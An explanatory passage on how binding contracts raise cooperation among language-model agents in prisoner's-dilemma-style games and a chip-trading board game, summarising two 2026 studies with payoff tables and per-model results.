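Agents may see a deal that benefits both sides but reject it because they cannot trust each other to keep it. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A binding contract can change this by requiring anyone who defects to pay the other agent 2 points:

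| An agent's own choice | Payoff if the other cooperates | Payoff if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 2 | 2 |
| Defect, with contract | 1 | 1 |

With the contract, cooperating is always better, and the joint payoff rises from 2 to 4. The payments only move points between the agents, so the increase comes entirely from the change in their choices.

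In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents write such contracts themselves in four similar games. The agents ran on six models or model settings and were instructed to maximise their own points. Each proposed a contract, the group voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect only if everyone accepted it. On a scale from 0% (the payoff when everyone defects) to 100% (the payoff when everyone cooperates), the average payoff rose from 7% without contracts to 80% with them.

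Some models gained more than others. Gemini 3 Flash, run without reasoning, averaged 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

Requiring everyone's consent is important to the design. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) cites the economists Jackson and Wilkie's finding that when all players can make binding promises, the promises do not always raise the total payoff, because players can use them to manipulate one another.

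Contracts can also help agents trade over time. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes a board game in which two copies of a model each try to reach a goal. Players must use a chip of a square's colour to enter it, and one player holds mostly red chips while the other holds mostly blue. A player that reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that fails earns nothing. In one version, players promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, but they can break the promise. In the other, they exchange chips immediately.

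The researchers compared three kinds of contract, each negotiated before the first move. The table gives the two players' total score as a share of the maximum, averaged over six models:

| Contract | Promises about later moves | Immediate exchange |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 81% |
| Payment for particular squares, enforced by code | 89% | 84% |
| Points for reaching the goal, enforced by code | 78% | 82% |
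| Payment for particular squares, in ordinary language | 75% | 73% |

Coded contracts for particular squares helped most when the agents would otherwise have had to rely on promises, which they broke about a third of the time. Putting the same kind of contract in ordinary language removed the benefit, even though another model read the negotiation and enforced the agreement. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to reach the goal. But agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many additional trades, often because they thought the contract was enough.

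On some boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. Coded contracts for particular squares raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. In about half of these contracts, each player paid for the same number of squares, which gave the stronger player nothing extra. To gain, the stronger player needed the other to pay for more squares than it did, and often had to take a new route through those squares. Only 6% of these games ended with both players scoring more than they could have alone.
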